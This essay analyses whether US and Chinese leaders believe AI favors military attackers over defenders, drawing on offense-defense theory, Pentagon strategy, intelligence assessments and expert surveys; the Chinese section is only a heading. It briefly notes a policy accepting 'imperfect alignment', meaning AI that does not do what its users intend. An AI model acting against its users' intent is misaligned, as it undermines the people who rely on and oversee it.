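# American and Chinese leaders' expectation that AI favors attackers: the evidence and its consequences

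## What it means for AI to favor attackers

The United States and China are adding artificial intelligence (AI) to their existing missiles, drones, sensors, air defenses, and units that break into computer networks. Officials in both capitals expect the technology to change war. That doesn't necessarily mean they expect it to make attacking easier than defending, an expectation that would affect how the two countries treat each other. *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) argues that if AI helps attackers, states will be better able to use force and more afraid that others will use it on them, which makes arms buildups and war more likely, whereas AI that helps defenders may have a calming effect.

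Scholars of international relations call the relative advantage of attackers and defenders the offense-defense balance. They have argued about it for decades, partly over what the phrase means.

### The balance as a ratio of costs

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis wrote that the offense has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land than to defend one's own. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (1998), defined the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to seize territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. A lower ratio is better for the attacker. Researchers who study AI still use the same idea. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on cyberattacks against organizations with outdated defenses,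 defines the balance as how much each side must invest to win, relative to the other.

Suppose a country spends 100 on defending a province, and its neighbor would need forces worth 300 to take it. The ratio of the attacker's spending to the defender's is then 3, and a neighbor with only 100 to spend has little hope of success. Now suppose AI lets the neighbor find and hit the defender's guns so efficiently that forces worth 80 are enough. The ratio falls to 0.8, and the neighbor can take the province with 20 left over. If the new ratio holds at higher levels of spending, the defender has to spend 375 instead of 100 to make the attacker need 300 again.

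The example leaves out the defender's own AI. If the defender buys it too, the same 100 might buy a defense that takes 240 to overcome, which would erase most of the attacker's gain. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on export controls for the most advanced AI models, applies this reasoning to cyberattacks: the balance shifts toward the attacker if the models cut the attacker's costs faster than the defender's. To tell whether AI favors the attacker, one therefore needs to know how much it cuts the defender's costs as well as the attacker's.

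A fall in the ratio from 3 to 2 helps the attacker, but defense is still cheaper than offense. Stephen Van Evera, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uses "offense dominant" for any situation in which offense is easier than usual, because he thinks that conquering is almost never easier than defending. So an official who says that AI favors the offense may mean that the ratio has fallen below 1, or only that it has fallen. Unless the official is more specific, the second reading is safer.

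An era of offensive advantage would be a period in which the ratio stays low across the main kinds of fighting. Historians describe such periods. In an account of Europe that Jervis cites, fortresses improved faster than the means of destroying them from the twelfth to the late thirteenth century, firearms gave attackers new advantages from the end of the fifteenth, and defenders regained much of their advantage after about 1660. Hammes, a research fellow at the US National Defense University, argues in *The Tactical Defense Becomes Dominant Again* (2021) that attackers have generally had the advantage in conventional battle since the Second World War, and that a group of new technologies, including AI, is now returning it to defenders. Hammes adds that technology alone does not cause these shifts, since cannons could break castles only once there were states with the money and organization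 to produce and maintain them.

### The security dilemma and Jervis's four worlds

The balance matters to relations between states because of the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less safe. Jervis's example is the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a fleet of that size could also raid any coast, cut off any rival's trade and isolate that rival's colonies, whether or not Britain intended to. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening anyone, but states have few options like that.

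Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on the offense-defense balance and on whether outsiders can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. Combining these two conditions gives four possible worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | Doubly dangerous. States that only want to keep what they have must arm and act like aggressors. | The dilemma operates, but rivals can often both be secure. |
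| **Offensive and defensive forces can be told apart** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible. Peaceful states can arm differently from aggressors and get warning of an attack. | Doubly stable. |

The numbers from the province show why the left-hand column is worse. If two rivals have 100 each, then at a ratio of 3 either can hold off the other with about 34. At a ratio of 0.8, either would need 125, a quarter more than the other has, and they cannot both have that advantage.

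Jervis illustrated the worlds with nuclear forces. In the most dangerous world, both sides rely on vulnerable missiles aimed at each other's missiles. In the safest, both rely on missiles carried by submarines, and neither has a good way to find the other's submarines. In the 1970s, submarine missiles were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets, so a country could build as many as it liked without endangering its rival's ability to retaliate. If navies learned to hunt submarines well, attack would gain the advantage, though a state could still show restraint by not building submarine-hunting forces. Jervis thought most of history belongs in the upper right, where attacking is usually harder than defending but the armies that defend fortifications can also be used to attack.

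AI probably pushes states toward the upper row. A foreign observer can count launchers and measure a runway, but cannot easily see what the software inside a weapon does, and the weapon's owner can change that software without moving anything. If so, whether states end up in the tolerable world or the doubly dangerous one depends on the balance between offense and defense.

A later paper, *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defense has a strong advantage, because a little spending on arms is then enough to keep the peace. As the offensive advantage grows, their welfare falls and then partly recovers. In this model, the effect of a shift toward offense therefore depends on how large the offensive advantage already is.

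### What leaders believe

Leaders can only estimate the ratio, and Jervis argued that they act on how vulnerable they feel, which can differ from how vulnerable they are. He placed Europe before 1914 close to the doubly dangerous world because its leaders thought attack was easy, and wrote that it would have been in the doubly stable one if they had understood their own weapons. The perceived offense-defense balance is therefore a separate variable from the real one. The evidence for it is what leaders say, write and order, while tests, exercises and wars provide evidence about the real balance.

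With AI, the perceived offense-defense balance could easily differ from the actual one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that AI can't be counted like planes or missiles and that assessments of its capabilities are often far off, so different parties are likely to reach different conclusions about the balance of power. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that even after a technology is in service, analysts can fail to notice how it has already changed the offense-defense balance.

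Two governments can also hold different estimates. If one puts the ratio at 0.8 and the other puts it at 3, the first will buy forces that look to the second far larger than defense requires. Jervis gives an example of how observers interpret arms that seem excessive. When Mussolini assured Neville Chamberlain in January 1939 that Hitler was arming for defensive reasons, Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for anyone to attack successfully, and asked why it wanted more arms. Chamberlain was right about Hitler, but the same reasoning would misjudge a government that was arming only out of fear.

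### Four claims that sound alike

People often claim that AI determines which side is stronger, that early adopters gain a lead in war, that striking first gives an advantage, or that attacking costs less than defending. Only the last claim means that AI favors attackers.

The claim about strength is the most common of them in general writing on the subject. Qi (2026), of Peking University, writes in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* that both countries view AI as a key factor in the future balance of military power. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) say much the same from the American side in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, arguing that the two countries are investing heavily in AI because it can greatly amplify a state's power. The strongest version of the claim is that AI could give a state a "decisive strategic advantage". *Demonstrating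 Restraint* (2026), which examines how a leading AI power could reassure others, describes this as the ability to get one's way across every lever of power and to keep that position indefinitely. All of these claims concern how much force each side can use. They don't establish how much force an attacker needs for each unit of defense, since a stronger army may simply be better at holding its ground.

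An adoption lead is the benefit of fielding a technology before a rival does. In a September 2026 article in a military journal, Emily Goldman, a strategist at the US National Security Agency, and the data scientist Robert Grossman argue that armed forces are racing to deploy AI when they should be racing for "analytic superiority", the advantage gained by collecting data, building models with it and putting those models into military systems (Goldman and Grossman 2026). The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* describes similar pressure on US forces to adopt AI faster, so that they stay competitive and keep deterring attack as rivals develop "intelligentized warfare", the Chinese military's term for war shaped by AI and autonomous systems. A country can want an adoption lead solely for deterrence, which is a defensive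 aim. The phrase "first-mover advantage" is ambiguous here because it can refer to being first to field a system or first to fire it.

A first-strike advantage is the gain from hitting first instead of being hit first. Hammes cites the naval tactician Wayne Hughes, who showed that the first fleet to land a successful "pulse" of attacks on an opposing fleet gains a major advantage. That holds for a fleet defending its own coast as much as for an invader's. Jervis had already separated the question of whether a dollar of defense can offset a dollar of attack from the question of whether, with existing forces, it is better to strike or to absorb the blow. He connected the cost question mainly to arms races and the timing question to the stability of a crisis. Often both answers favor the same side, but they can differ. Two countries that keep their aircraft on open runways and their armies behind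 excellent fortifications could each wreck the other's air force by surprise, but neither could then take a town. Hammes similarly distinguishes "offense domination," in which the aggressor has an advantage it can use throughout the war, from a successful opening attack, which often gives only a temporary gain and runs out of strength before it reaches its goals.

Hammes describes, and disputes, one example of the claim that attack is cheaper than defense. The conventional wisdom about war in space has been that attackers will win because weapons that destroy satellites cost less than satellites, an argument based only on relative cost. Hammes answers that militaries can now spread the work over many small satellites and replace lost ones quickly. On AI itself, Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) argue in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* that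 offensive uses are often easier to develop and deploy, since exploiting an existing weakness takes less planning and coordination than protecting everything. They are concerned with harm to society at large, such as disinformation and cybercrime, so their argument illustrates a claim of offensive advantage but is weak evidence about armies.

One can test whether a claim is about offensive advantage by imagining that the country with the AI wants only to keep what it has. If the claim is still just as true, it is about something else, such as military power in general. This rules out "AI will decide the military balance" and "whoever adopts AI first will have the edge", but not "AI makes it cheaper to break through a defense than to build one".

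### Why existing forces matter

AI affects conflict by making other tools work better, and which side gains depends on the tool. Software that recognizes targets in sensor images can help a cruise missile find a command post behind enemy lines, or help an air defense battery pick out the incoming missile. Corsi and colleagues call advanced AI generally agnostic between offense and defense, and add that a single system can favor offense in one area of use and defense in another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the same pattern in computer security, where a tool that finds software flaws helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them.

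Militaries have used AI for both attack and defense in recent wars. Rasanah's *Warfare in the Age of AI* (2025) discusses Ukraine's June 2025 strike, in which AI-enabled drones destroyed Russian bombers parked at their bases, alongside Israel's use of AI-assisted air defenses against Iranian missiles and drones. These cases make it hard to argue that AI helps only attackers or only defenders, but they do not show which it helps more.

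Whether AI favors attackers also depends on what the forces have to do. Hammes expects AI to turn data from commercial satellites and other sensors into nearly constant surveillance, so that any unit that moves can be seen and hit from far away. He thinks this helps defenders more, because attackers usually have to move and defenders often do not. He allows for exceptions, such as Azerbaijan breaking through Armenian defenses because it had modern weapons and ideas while Armenia still relied on those of the last century. Garfinkel and Dafoe add that the size of the forces matters too, since more soldiers or drones on both sides will tend to help the attacker while numbers are low, and the defender once there are enough to cover the weak points. An official's expectation about "AI" is therefore usually about its use in particular weapons and numbers against a particular opponent.

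### An anti-ship missile on an island

The definition must cover cases that are hard to classify, including one that is central to American and Chinese planning. Suppose an island puts missiles on trucks, with AI that can distinguish a troop transport from a decoy. The missiles are tactically offensive, since they fly out to sea and sink ships, but their purpose is to prevent an invasion.

The cost ratio can handle this case because it depends on what it costs to take the island, not on which way the missile flies. Suppose the island spends 100 on defense and the invader needs 300 to take it. If the island spends another 10 on missiles, the invader needs 450, because it must pay for escorts and for the transports it will lose. The ratio of the invader's spending to the island's rises from 3 to a little over 4, so the missile favors defense. Admiral Samuel Paparo of US Indo-Pacific Command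 also described defense in terms of cost, in remarks reported in GovCIO Media's *U.S. Faces New Era of AI-Driven Conflict with China*. He said large numbers of unmanned systems could provide a "denial defense" that would make an assault on the first island chain prohibitively expensive. The chain is the line of islands off China's coast that includes Taiwan.

But the same missile, placed on the invader's coast and aimed at ships bringing help to the island, makes the invasion cheaper and lowers the ratio. Jervis gives an example on land from 1973, when Egypt could attack Israel only because anti-aircraft missiles, a defensive weapon, covered its troops as they advanced. The balance is therefore a property of a particular situation, including the territory, the forces and the distance from shore, and not of a weapon. It also depends on competence. *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*,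 by Cogan and Panda, assesses Taiwan's drones with indicators drawn from Glaser and Kaufmann, including cost and how each side uses its forces. It finds that drones can raise an invader's losses and complicate its supply, provided Taiwan buys them economically, can keep producing them and changes its doctrine to suit.

### Can anyone class weapons as offensive or defensive?

Critics of the whole approach think cases like the island missile are the rule. The Diplomat's *AirSea Battle, A2/AD and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2013), an article on the military balance in the Western Pacific, treats this as one of the most damaging criticisms of the theory. It quotes the political scientist Michael Brown's summary of the criticism, which is that whether a weapon is offensive or defensive depends on the situation in which someone uses it. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish diplomat at the disarmament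 talks between the world wars, made the same point when he said that a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Tanks led the German breakthrough into France in 1940, but a well-placed French tank reserve might have cut it off.

The British foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, answered at the time that some cases clearly fall on one side or the other even if no fine line can be drawn. Jervis agreed and tried to identify some. Fortifications and fixed guns can keep an enemy out but cannot occupy its land. Short range makes a weapon more useful for defense, while weapons that rely on surprise or are especially good at breaking fortifications suit the attacker. Jervis also proposed asking whether a country would need the weapon if its enemy had none, which works better than inspecting the weapon. Germany would have needed tanks even if France had none,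 because it had no other way through the French lines, while France would have needed them only if Germany had them.

AI is hard to classify by that comparison. A country with no designs on its neighbors would want good target recognition even if nobody else had it, and so would an aggressor. Particular systems are easier to classify. A short-range interceptor steered by AI differs from a long-range strike drone, even if they share much of their code. The criticism therefore mostly succeeds as an objection to sorting AI itself into offensive and defensive kinds.

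The difficulty of sorting weapons into offensive and defensive does less harm to the cost ratio, because one can ask whether taking a given piece of territory has become cheaper without classifying each weapon. But the ratio is still hard to measure. According to a Cato Institute essay on cyber conflict, scholars became confused about how to measure the balance, and even about its central variables. Lieber, in *Grasping the Technological Peace*, looked at railroads, the revolution in artillery and small arms, the tank and nuclear weapons. He disputed the usual view that some innovations favor offense and others defense, though he accepted that technology can occasionally do one or the other. Glaser and Kaufmann wrote their article to answer the charge that nobody can measure the balance. Their definition makes the task manageable for one border and two known armies. A single figure for "AI"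 across all of war is probably impossible to calculate, and an official who offers one is reporting a belief.

### Whose beliefs, and what counts as evidence

The beliefs that matter most are those of the people who can order forces built or used: political leaders, senior officials, senior officers, and the legislators who vote on funding. Political scientists call them elites. Professors and think-tank researchers advise this group and sometimes join it, but they are not part of it. Paparo's remarks are direct evidence of what a senior commander expects. Qi's account of the two governments' views and Hammes's article are indirect evidence. Goldman is a strategist at a government agency, but Goldman's article is not a statement of the agency's position.

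Decisions and doctrine are the best evidence. Troops train by doctrine, and a government suffers if it bases decisions on a wrong estimate, so both are likely to reflect what leaders believe. Surveys come next because researchers can ask many people the same direct question about attack and defense, but middle-ranking officers are far easier to survey than ministers. Interviewers can reach more senior people and ask follow-up questions, but their choice of interviewees may skew the results, and interviewees may guard what they say. OpenAI, for instance, drew on discussions with national security experts for a February 2026 paper on AI and international security, and the company has a commercial interest in how governments see the technology. Public speeches are about as strong as interviews as evidence. When Paparo says an assault would be prohibitively expensive, he is describing a plan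 and also addressing Beijing.

Procurement doesn't rank higher, even though spending is hard to fake, because the same purchase can reflect opposite beliefs. As with the island missile, a government may buy AI-guided missiles because it thinks attack has become easy or because it thinks the missiles will stop an attack. Military journals rank last because their contributors argue with one another, promote their own branch of service and often write about what they would like their superiors to believe. The journals are stronger evidence when many contributors agree or when their ideas later appear in doctrine. Outsiders can seldom survey or interview senior Chinese leaders, so researchers studying Beijing have to rely on these journals more than their rank justifies.

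## What American officials expect

American officials have argued for more than a decade that AI will change war. Most of their statements are about how strong AI will make the United States and how quickly the country must adopt it. Few have compared how much AI helps attackers with how much it helps defenders, and those who have were mostly talking about computer networks.

### From the Third Offset to 2023

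In November 2014 Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced what became the Third Offset Strategy, a search for technologies that would restore the American military lead. The United States had twice used technology to offset the Soviet Union's larger forces, with nuclear weapons in the 1950s and with stealth aircraft and precision weapons from the 1970s. By 2014 China and Russia had their own precision missiles that could reach American bases and ships. Robert Work, the deputy secretary who led the effort, looked to AI and autonomous systems for the next advantage.

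Work said he aimed to strengthen conventional deterrence, which means persuading rivals that a non-nuclear attack would fail. The Third Offset therefore involved claims about both military strength and a lead in adopting technology, since the first two offsets had lasted only until rivals caught up. Pentagon officials worried at the time about the relative cost of attack and defense, because an interceptor often costs more than the missile it stops. Their concern was missiles rather than AI, and they hoped new technology would make defense cheaper.

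Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt as chair and Work as vice chair. In *AI and the Future of National Intelligence*, a chapter of their 2021 final report, the commissioners wrote that intelligence would benefit from rapid adoption of AI more than any other national security mission, because sensors collect more data than analysts can handle. Elsewhere in the report, they warned that people without AI could not keep up with AI-enabled cyberattacks, drone swarms or missiles. This warning compares defenders who have AI with those who don't, so it doesn't show whether the commissioners expected attackers or defenders to gain once both had it.

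The Pentagon replaced its 2018 AI strategy in 2023. In remarks posted by Joint Base San Antonio, Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, spoke of "deterring and defending against aggression" and said that AI could make commanders' decisions faster and more accurate. She thought this could be decisive both in deterring a fight and in winning one. Her claim would be just as true for a country that only wanted to defend itself, so it is about military strength in general rather than an advantage for attackers.

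### The AI Acceleration Strategy

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, set out its current policy in a memorandum that Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on January 9. Hegseth wrote that AI will "re-define the character of military affairs over the next decade" and described the change as a race. He ordered the department to become an "AI-first" force and to build on its lead over its adversaries.

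The memo begins with seven projects. Swarm Forge pairs combat units with technology companies to try out ways of fighting "with and against" AI-enabled forces. Agent Network develops AI agents that help commanders with everything from planning a campaign to striking a target, and Ender's Foundry speeds up simulations. Of the two intelligence projects, Open Arsenal is supposed to turn technical intelligence into weapons in hours instead of years, and Project Grant is supposed to move deterrence from "static postures" to "dynamic pressure." The last two projects give AI models and agents to the department's three million military and civilian personnel.

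Under the heading "Speed Wins," Hegseth told the department to treat cycle times and adoption rates as "decisive variables" and to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment," meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend. Vendors must be able to deliver their newest models within 30 days of public release. A board that meets monthly can waive any rule not set in law. Officials will rank AI projects by speed and impact.

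All of this concerns how fast a large organization buys, installs and updates software, not how fast an attack succeeds. In remarks published by Air University, the Air Force's education center, Hegseth said "Speed wins; speed dominates," then immediately added that the department's AI office would define measures of "deployment velocity." The official announcement, the Department of War's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, likewise promises to extend the American lead in deploying military AI. In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026), an analyst interprets the strategy as resting on a single premise, that the side that learns and fields fastest wins. The services have taken up the same theme. In the Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, Secretary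 Troy Meink says the service must carry out its own plan to keep its dominance in air and space.

The memo's more aggressive language is compatible with defense as well as attack. Hegseth wants AI to "compound the lethality" of American forces and agents to help with the kill chain, the series of steps from finding a target to hitting it. A defender trying to sink an invasion fleet needs lethal weapons and a fast kill chain as much as the invader does. A fast kill chain could give an advantage to whoever strikes first, but Hegseth doesn't draw that conclusion. Project Grant is stronger evidence that he expects AI to favor attackers, because "dynamic pressure" suggests acting against a rival instead of waiting for it to act. Still, Hegseth presents the project as a form of deterrence and describes it in one sentence.

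The memo's urgency is weak evidence that Hegseth doesn't expect AI to make defense much cheaper than attack. If it did, a country could fall well behind and still be safe, as the defender of the province could when the cost ratio was 3, so there would be less reason to hurry. But the urgency could have other explanations. American forces would have to cross an ocean to help Taiwan, so they might need a lead even if AI favored defense. Hegseth also spends much of the memo attacking slow procedures, and he may stress urgency to push the bureaucracy to change.

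The strategy is therefore good evidence that the Pentagon's leaders believe adopting AI faster than rivals gives an advantage, but not that they believe AI favors attackers, because Hegseth never compares attack with defense.

### The intelligence agencies' threat assessment

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) publishes the intelligence agencies' joint annual assessment of threats to the United States. AI is far more prominent in the 2026 assessment than in the previous two, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). In 2024 the agencies discussed AI mainly as a source of economic disruption, fake content, surveillance and possible new weapons. In 2025 they noted Russia's use of AI on the battlefield, particularly to defend against drones. In 2026 they treat AI as affecting every other threat.

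ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) states that a leading global role in AI gives the United States a "first-mover advantage." The phrase refers to being first to develop a technology, though it could be misread as a claim about striking first. The next sentence is about economic competitiveness and national security, and the following pages use the phrase in the same sense for quantum computing, where several governments are investing billions to secure a first-mover advantage.

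The analysts write that future warfare will require rapid adaptation "both on the offense and defense," and cite Ukraine, where each side has devised new measures and countermeasures within weeks. They expect drones, commercial satellite images and AI to give many militaries real-time surveillance and targeting. They also note that AI could affect both offensive and defensive cyber operations. They don't say in any of these passages whether offense or defense gains more.

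The analysts expect the number of missiles that can hit the United States to grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. They are almost certain that rivals will plan to combine advanced missiles with cheap, expendable weapons to strain American defenses. An official who read this might conclude that attack is getting cheaper, but the cause would be mass production, and the analysts don't attribute it to AI.

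In the assessment, American analysts also predict that making American satellites safer will pose a "security dilemma" for competitors and probably push them toward new weapons and more aggressive strategies.

Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, presented the assessment to the Senate Intelligence Committee in March. In written testimony, Gabbard (2026) predicted that AI would accelerate threats in cyberspace and that "both cyber operators and defenders" would use it to become faster and more effective. Her example was an attack in August 2025, in which hackers used an AI tool to steal data and extort governments, hospitals, emergency services and religious institutions. She emphasized danger, as one would expect in a briefing about threats, but did not claim that attackers would gain more than defenders.

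### A survey of 111 national security professionals

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, surveyed national security professionals between April 30 and July 15, 2026, with support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The think tank sent 350 invitations, and 111 people completed the survey, 16 of them in an interview (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, *AI and the Future of National Security*, 2026).

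About 87 percent of the respondents work or have worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. Of those, 47 percent have served in the Pentagon, 36 percent in the State Department and 33 percent in the White House or its agencies. The group includes former under secretaries, former assistant secretaries and retired generals. The researchers recruited respondents through their own professional networks and referrals from those contacts, not at random, and they acknowledge that the sample probably overrepresents people who consider AI an important policy issue.

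The survey included more than 70 questions. Two compared attack with defense, one in cyberspace and the other with biological and chemical weapons. Only respondents with relevant expertise answered those two.

| | Cyberspace | Biological and chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| **Respondents in the section** | 42 | 25 |
| **Expect AI to favor attack** | 57% | 52% |
| **Expect AI to favor defense** | Not given in the report's text | 12% |
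| **Expect a rough balance** | Not given in the report's text | 24% |
| **Unsure** | Not given in the report's text | 12% |

These are the clearest statements of belief in an offensive advantage that any group of American security professionals has given, but they come from small groups. The cyber majority is about 24 people, and the biological and chemical majority is 13.

Among the cyber respondents, 88 percent also expected AI to make cyber defense significantly or transformationally better, and 81 percent thought every defensive capability on the list was very likely to improve. Most still expected AI to favor attackers, at least at first. The two views are compatible if attackers' costs fall faster than defenders'.

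The open-ended answers suggest that these experts had weakly defended organizations in mind. One respondent wrote that AI "lowers the cost of offense for criminals" and widens the gap between large organizations and small ones. Another named water systems, rural power companies and town governments as the most exposed targets. These would matter in a war with China, but they are much easier to break into than a well-run military network. The answers about biological and chemical threats have even less to do with war between great powers. Many of those respondents worried that AI would make attacks easier for people with little skill, and they disagreed about whether small groups or states were the main danger.

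Tkeshelashvili and colleagues did not ask respondents whether AI would make it easier to take territory, sink a fleet or break through air defenses. This is surprising, since they write that the academic debate about the offense-defense balance, starting with Jervis, shaped several of their questions. All 111 respondents did rank their concerns about military AI. The top concern, which 62 percent put in their top three, was that AI would speed up operations beyond what human commanders can control. Fully autonomous lethal weapons came second, and losing American technological superiority to an adversary's AI came third. Respondents also worried about swarms overwhelming American defenses. This was the concern closest to conventional attack and defense, but respondents could hold it without thinking that swarms will usually beat the defenses against them.

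The same caution applies to the finding that 54 percent expect AI to increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, while 7 percent expect it to reduce the risk. Respondents might expect escalation because AI will make attack easier, or because of false alarms, lost human control or rivalry. The 42 people who answered the nuclear questions were most afraid of an accidental war started by an AI error or misread data, which has little to do with how easy it is to attack. When asked more generally how AI would affect conflict, the largest group of respondents, 32 percent, was unsure.

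### What security leaders told OpenAI

*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026) reports on OpenAI's interviews with senior national security leaders and with experts on the economics of AI. OpenAI's commercial interest matters because the company chose which quotations to print, and the paper concludes, among other things, that policymakers need better information from AI companies.

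The interviewees often said adoption was the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, said that the military effect of AI depends mainly on how well armed forces absorb it, and compared a force that can't to a person at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. Pat Fitch, deputy director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, said the most important thing was to "get there first" so that AI could produce real advances as fast as possible. Fitch's examples were fusion energy and a cheap electric car, so the claim was about national power in general. Both statements fit Hegseth's memo, although Danzig put more weight on absorbing AI than on acquiring it quickly.

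The experts warned that AI could shorten the time leaders have to decide on the use of force, make war less politically damaging for them and make "riskless warfare" seem normal. These warnings are the closest thing in the interviews to a belief that attack will get easier. If a government can send machines instead of soldiers, fewer of its soldiers will die and it will face less opposition at home. That probably helps an aggressor more than its victim, because people usually support a war in defense of their own country anyway. Leaders might therefore find it easier to start a war, but the cost of defeating the other side's forces could stay the same, so the usual measure of the balance between attack and defense would not show the change.

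Shorter decision times put pressure on both sides in a crisis, and might create a first-strike advantage if a government feared losing its forces before it could respond. The interviewees also said that AI could undermine defense through cyberattacks and biological threats, the same two areas where the survey's respondents expected attackers to gain. Anne Neuberger, a former White House cybersecurity official, worried about enemies using AI to find American forces, whose operations follow patterns, but also called AI a massive opportunity.

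Pruet and colleagues describe two scenarios of their own, separate from what the interviewees said. In one, AI speeds up research on undersea sensors tenfold, so that new American missile submarines become easy to find long before the end of their planned service. In the other, AI is about to give a country's rival a sudden, decisive advantage, which they argue gives the country that is falling behind more reason to attack first. The paper lists AI's effect on the offense-defense balance as an open question that depends on unresolved technical uncertainties.

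No one interviewed expressed confidence in predicting the future. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who led the Pentagon's first AI center, said decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it can't add four-digit numbers. People who hear such conflicting claims are unlikely to have a firm estimate of how much AI will cut each side's costs.

### Mythos and "unilateral disarmament"

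The strongest language from American officials concerns Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic that can find weaknesses in software and potentially exploit them. At the time, Anthropic and the Pentagon were in a dispute over Anthropic's request for assurances that the military would not use its products for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, which the Pentagon refused to give. In July 2026 the Air Force ordered contractors to remove Anthropic's products by September 1, but about a month later it told them they didn't have to do so immediately. Meanwhile the National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks into foreign networks and protects American military networks, kept testing Mythos.

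In August, The New York Times described the agency's reasons in reporting published by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Senior NSA officials argued that without Mythos it would be far harder to find and repair weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems. Current and former officials said the agency was also running critical tests of whether the model could break into highly protected foreign networks. A senior official who had recently left the government said shutting down the use of Mythos would amount to "unilateral disarmament."

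The official clearly believed that the United States would be weaker without Mythos, but the two quoted words about disarmament don't establish a belief that AI favors attackers, because a country can also disarm by giving up defenses. The reporters mention the model's potential for offensive operations in the same sentence, but that explanation is theirs. The serving officials wanted Mythos for both offense and defense, and the reporting doesn't show which they expected to gain more from.

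Other officials were just as alarmed and no more specific. According to Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race*, which summarizes the same reporting, CIA Director John Ratcliffe said that comparing AI to "digital nuclear weapons" was not misplaced. The comparison shows how powerful Ratcliffe thinks AI is, but nuclear weapons are a poor example of a technology that makes attack easy, because they make conquest harder when both sides can retaliate after being hit. Jen Easterly, a former head of the federal agency that protects civilian networks, said that the basic cyber threats existed before AI and that AI could greatly increase their speed and scale, but her statement doesn't cover what defenders might gain.

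### Spending on defense

American leaders are investing in defense, which they might have considered a waste of money if they were convinced that AI favored attackers. The administration is building Golden Dome, a missile defense system for the United States that will include weapons in space. President Trump put its cost at $175 billion in May 2025, and Congress approved roughly $25 billion that summer as a first installment. In August 2025 Hegseth also ordered the creation of a joint task force to develop and buy defenses against small drones.

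Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has said that AI makes possible a kind of missile defense that would otherwise fail. He told Pirate Wires, a technology and politics publication, that a weapon in orbit might have 90 seconds to see, target and shoot down a missile moving at five times the speed of sound. Stationing people in space to do this would be impractical, so the system has to be automated. AI could tell a warhead from a decoy and choose which weapon to fire.

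SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* recounts that the Golden Dome discussion was part of Michael's dispute with Anthropic over autonomous weapons. Missile defense is the most sympathetic case for those weapons, which gave him a reason to choose it as his example. He didn't say that AI would make stopping a missile cheaper than launching one. Rivals are expected to have five times as many missiles by 2035, so a shield could work much better than today's and still cost more than the attack it stops.

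Spending on Golden Dome, like other procurement, is consistent with believing that attackers have the advantage or that defenders do. It rules out only the most extreme belief, that defense is hopeless. Missile defense can also help an attacker. ODNI thinks Chinese officials probably fear that Golden Dome will make Washington more willing to use force against China in a crisis.

Admiral Paparo's remarks about defending the first island chain with unmanned systems are better evidence of belief in defense, because they concern how much an attacker would lose. When asked where AI offers the US military the most, 73 percent of the survey's respondents chose cyber defense and network resilience, the most common answer.

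### How strong is the American evidence?

The evidence is strong that American leaders believe in an adoption lead. Hegseth committed the department to that belief in a binding order, and officials of both parties had expressed it for years before. The evidence that American leaders expect AI to favor attackers is weaker. It is moderate for cyberspace, where a small majority of a small group of specialists expects attackers to gain more. It is almost nonexistent for conventional war, where the clearest statement by a senior commander suggests the opposite.

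This does not show that American leaders expect AI to favor defense or to make no difference. Hegseth's memo is about adopting technology, and an official could have written it while privately believing that attack will soon be easy. The threat assessment covers dangers to the United States, so how well American attacks or defenses would work is largely outside its scope. The memo also refers to classified annexes, and ODNI offers policymakers further information in classified settings. If the Pentagon has estimated how AI changes the cost of defending Taiwan, the estimate is probably classified.

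The sources also overlap more than they seem to. OpenAI quotes Shanahan, who also co-wrote the survey's foreword, and both projects drew their participants from people who already think about AI and security. Many of these people have left government. The record includes almost no members of Congress, who decide how much money goes to missiles and interceptors, although 17 percent of the survey's respondents with government experience had worked in or for Congress.

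A better survey could ask serving officers and congressional staff whether a Chinese landing on Taiwan would be easier or harder in 2035 if both sides had adopted AI, and then ask the same about an American strike on Chinese missile bases. Both questions would matter because an official might expect AI to help the defender in a landing but the attacker in a strike.

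## What Chinese officials and military writers expect

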